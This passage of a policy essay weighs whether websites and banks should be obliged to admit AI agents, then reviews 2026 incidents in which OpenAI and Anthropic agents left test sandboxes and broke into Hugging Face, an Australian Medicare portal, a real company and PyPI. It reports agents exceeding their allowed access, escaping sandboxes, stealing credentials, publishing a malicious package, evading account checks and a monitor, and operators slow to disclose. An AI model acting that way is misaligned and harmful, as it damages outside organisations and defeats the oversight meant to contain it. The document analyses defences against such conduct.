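| Why the owner may refuse | For almost any reason | On evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access |
| What it costs to enter | Whatever the owner charges | Nothing for basic access |
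| What happens to an agent that declares itself | The owner can block it more easily | The bank has to let it in |

The last row matters most for controlling agents. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify its assistant and intended to block the assistant once it was identified. After the Ninth Circuit's ruling, Perplexity has even less reason to comply, since the CFAA probably doesn't cover an undeclared assistant on the user's own computer. Under PSD2, a company that identifies itself gains a right that anonymous companies lack. A duty to admit qualified agents can therefore improve an owner's security, because it gives operators a reason to identify themselves and so reduces the number of disguised visitors. AT&T's network opened similarly after the Carterfone decision, except that approval applied to the device and not to the company behind it.

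Owners still have good arguments for discretion. They pay for the servers and handle the complaints when an agent orders the wrong item. They also know their weak points better than a regulator does, and they can change a policy in an afternoon, while PSD2 took almost four years to go from adoption to working technical rules. The threats from agents are changing faster than that. A duty to admit agents would also make owners depend on the regulator's licensing decisions. If a regulator approves a careless operator, every bank in 27 countries has to admit it until somebody can produce evidence of fraud.

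Licensing also keeps people out. A person who runs an open model on a laptop has no certificate, and a start-up might not have €50,000 in capital, let alone a compliance officer. The start-up can work through another company's licence for a fee. This is still better than Amazon's store, where no amount of capital can buy a right of entry, but it's much less open than the early web.

The strongest reason for a duty to admit agents is that the customer has nowhere else to go. Somebody whose agent can't use Amazon can buy the same kettle at Walmart, and Amazon loses the sale. The risk of losing sales may be enough to make many shops admit agents without any law, and it has already persuaded some. But a person's bank balance exists only at their bank, and moving to another bank is a lot of trouble. An airline is somewhere in between, because it has competitors on a popular route like Lisbon to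 Berlin, but a customer who already holds a ticket needs that airline to change it.

A duty also needs a clear description of what the agent may do. PSD2's duty is easy to describe because it covers only two simple functions, reading a payment account and starting a payment from it, and doesn't extend to share portfolios or mortgages. For an airline, a regulator would have to define searching, holding a seat, paying and cancelling, and then decide how many searches are reasonable for an agent that never buys. Delta could reasonably object to an unlimited duty of that kind. A narrower duty to let a customer's chosen agent view and change a ticket the customer has already paid for would be much easier to define, and it would apply exactly where the customer can't go to a competitor.

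## The agent break-ins of 2026: what access controls could have stopped

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems while the companies were training or testing them. Neither company intended this, and most of the evidence comes from their own reports. Checking the agents' identities would probably have prevented few of the break-ins, because the agents used other people's credentials or needed none. Identity checks might have shortened the search for whoever was responsible, which took between nine days and several months.

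### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, with their usual safeguards switched off, could attack computers. The agents worked in a sandbox, a closed environment without direct internet access. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and agents that got stuck started looking for the answers elsewhere. According to OpenAI, the agents reached the internet on 8 July through a flaw in a service that supplied them with software packages, and identified Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that people share and download, as a possible source of the solutions.

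On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens, which work like passwords, in a public dataset on Hugging Face. Over the next three days, agents used exposed tokens and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to take over parts of its infrastructure, read private data and download four private code repositories.

The agents had got out of OpenAI's sandbox, past Hugging Face's login and through the barriers inside its network. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that they also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four public services run by other companies. The agents stored files in one outside account and relayed traffic through a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company.

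Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the break-in and that its logs contained more than 17,000 events. The company worked out that an autonomous agent was responsible but didn't know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

OpenAI had the better chance to notice. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs. Agents had already reached the internet in May. On 27 June an alarm led staff to agents misusing the package service, but they let the test continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI added some protections and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents got out through a different flaw the next day.

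Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI discovered its own link to the break-in on 20 July, after an alarm about activity on its systems. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. The name of an OpenAI server also appeared in Hugging Face's evidence.

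OpenAI then shut down the model mainly responsible, removed the package service from the research environment and restricted outgoing connections. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their tokens.

### The Medicare portal, June 2026

An earlier break-in became public only later. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released.

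The only access point here was the portal's public reporting page. A flaw let the agent give the server instructions without an account or password. The agent read internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

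OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, after searching the records of "billions" of training and test runs. It waited 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

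Albanese ordered a forensic investigation, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026). The government also set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the case strengthened its plans for an AI safety law in 2027. OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that the company named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed and set up its own local taskforce. In October, OpenAI's strategy chief told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had introduced measures to prevent a repeat, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

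### Claude's security tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left a connection open.

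In one test, the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Claude attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows. In another test, an agent scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

The third case involved PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install software written in Python. A model called Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package there. It needed an email address to open an account and a phone number to get the email address. It couldn't find a free number, and its attempts to pay for one failed. It eventually found a disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked, opened an account and published the package.

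PyPI's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour. By then 15 systems had installed and run it, including a malware scanner at a security company. Claude used credentials from that scanner to get into the company's database. PyPI could see a new account, its email address and the package. The two organisations that Anthropic reached first hadn't noticed the break-ins.

Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs but missed some records. In August it found a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Anthropic has since added monitoring and set stricter conditions for outside companies that run its tests. METR, an independent evaluator, is investigating.

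Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to training failures, because Claude had apparently believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation and concluded that Claude had acted recklessly and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers replayed parts of the PyPI test with stronger hints that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

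### How long it took to trace the agents

| Break-in | Did the owner notice? | When the operator found it | When the owner learned who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Yes, by 16 July | 20 July | 20 July, after 9 days |
| Medicare portal, 19 June | No sign of it before OpenAI's email | By 12 August | OpenAI emailed after 83 days |
| First three Claude cases, April at the earliest | Two of the three hadn't | 24 July | From 27 July, up to nearly 4 months later |
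| Fourth Claude case, January | Not reported | August | After 7 months or more |

The operators could have found all these break-ins much earlier, because the evidence was already in their own records. A better way to identify agents would not have made anyone read those records or shortened the 29 days OpenAI waited before telling Australia.

Tracing also depends on whether the operator is willing to admit what happened. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents hijacked a German wiki, only after Reuters wrote about it, even though some employees had known for weeks.

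An identifier would be most useful to an owner that has already noticed an attack. If the traffic had carried OpenAI's signature, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI as soon as it detected the break-in, which would have saved at least four days. But the agents left the sandbox by a route OpenAI hadn't planned, so software that signs traffic at the normal exit might not have signed theirs. They also relayed some of their traffic through other companies' services. Investigators tracing that traffic would first have found an innocent customer of those services, and a registered pseudonym attached to the customer's account would have identified the same customer.

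### Would identification have kept the agents out?

Hugging Face checked identity by requiring a token, and the agents had valid ones. Anyone can copy such a token, so having one doesn't prove who the visitor is.

If the 14 tokens had been tied to their owners' private keys, the agents could not have used them unless the owners had published the keys as well. This would be less convenient for users, who could no longer paste a token into any program that needs it. Tying tokens to keys might still not have stopped the attack, since the agents were also finding flaws in Hugging Face's systems.

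Identification would have helped even less in Australia. The statistics portal was open to the public, so there was no reason to identify visitors. The agent got in through a fault in the page, which it could have exploited just as well with a signed request.

PyPI's account checks came closest to working, because they forced Claude to look for an email address and then a phone number. But they accepted a disposable email address from a service that wasn't on the block list. A stricter check, such as requiring a verified phone number from every new publisher, might have stopped this agent, but it would also exclude some honest programmers and make it harder to publish anonymously.

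### Rate limits and proof of configuration

A rate limit would probably have missed most of this activity. Hugging Face's 17,000 events averaged about four a minute over three days, while an airline's website might allow a single visitor ten requests a minute. The events probably came in bursts, and not all of them were web requests, but the agents had many accounts and machines to divide their work among.

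The agent that scanned 9,000 targets may likewise have sent each one only a few requests, so no target had much reason to slow it down. The company running the test could have seen all 9,000. Anthropic's test runs lasted at most about 34 hours, so the agent averaged more than four new targets a minute. An hourly cap on the number of new addresses a test machine may contact would have caught this quickly.

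A delay seems more useful than a rate limit at PyPI, because Claude needed only one package to do harm. If PyPI held the first package from each new account until its automatic checks had finished, none of the 15 systems could have installed Claude's package. Honest newcomers would also have to wait, perhaps for an hour. Programmers can also protect themselves by waiting a day before they install anything new, though a malware scanner can't wait like this.

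The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack would easily have failed attestation, since it was a research prototype that no website would have had on an approved list. But Hugging Face would have had to demand proof of configuration from every person and program with a token, and the agents also had ways to get in without logging in properly.

Verifying the sandbox would have been more useful than verifying the agent. Anthropic and Irregular had different understandings of whether the test machines could reach the internet, and trying to open a web page from one of them could have settled the question. A signed report of the machine's network settings would have answered it for every run. Such a report would not have helped OpenAI, whose package service was running as approved but contained a flaw that nobody there knew about.

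### Security at the target and at the exit

Ordinary security would have prevented more. Anthropic says Claude got into the organisations' systems through weak passwords and pages that required no login, and found no complex flaws. The Medicare portal needed a repair. Hugging Face could have found the 14 tokens by searching its own public datasets, and cancelled them before an agent saw them. But not every owner can keep up with agents that find unknown flaws, as OpenAI's agents did in both OpenAI's systems and Hugging Face's.

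The other place to stop an agent is where it leaves its operator's network. A short list of permitted destinations would have contained Claude in all four tests. OpenAI had restrictions of this kind, but its agents got around them through the package service, so the company now recommends several independent barriers. But some agents need the open web. The one researching medical spending presumably did, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test in which the model took unauthorised actions.

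For such agents, the operator can have a second AI model review risky actions before they happen. OpenAI ran the review system from its commercial products on records of the Hugging Face attack, and the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Anthropic's new live monitors also reliably caught the behaviour in its own cases. But another Anthropic monitor, which checks for sabotage and recklessness afterwards, would have missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the internet as simulated.

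A clear warning on a login page would be easy to add and might deter some agents. Claude Opus 4.7, the model that attacked the company with the same name as its fictional target, knew that the company was real but assumed it was allowed to attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Like a robots.txt file, though, a warning could not stop an agent that ignored it.

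### Do strict checks drive agents elsewhere?

If mainstream services require identification, agents may move to hosts that don't and pay with cryptocurrency. The PyPI case shows this on a small scale. When Mythos 5 couldn't get a free phone number, it tried to use credentials for online payment services and to find cryptocurrency. It ended up at the email provider with the weakest checks. But the checks slowed it down, and it never got the money or the phone number.

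Hadfield and colleagues suggest training agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly tells them to use it. They prefer this to extending banks' identity checks across the whole economy, which they consider onerous and hard to apply evenly. Training is cheaper, but it is least reliable in the cases that matter here. Mythos 5 searched for cryptocurrency during a hacking exercise unrelated to money, and a criminal can choose a model without such training.

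Their suggestion that agents should need identification to rent AI chips seems more promising. An agent can easily find another email provider, but a capable model needs expensive hardware to run on, and fewer companies rent that out. Somebody who already owns the hardware would escape the check.

Owners can also refuse traffic from hosts that don't check their customers, just as American telephone companies must refuse calls from carriers that the FCC has removed from its database. Careless hosts would lose business, but the refusal would also block their honest customers, some of whom may have chosen the host for privacy or because it was cheap. An agent could still reach the target through a stolen account at a respectable host, as OpenAI's agents did.

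Displacement was a minor problem in 2026 because the agents depended on their operators. Claude never copied itself to another host, and OpenAI could shut down its own tests and models. A criminal's agent would have no such operator to stop it, and OpenAI expects criminals to start using groups of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. Criminals can pick the host with the weakest checks, so a website that relies on hosts to screen its visitors is only as safe as the worst host it accepts.
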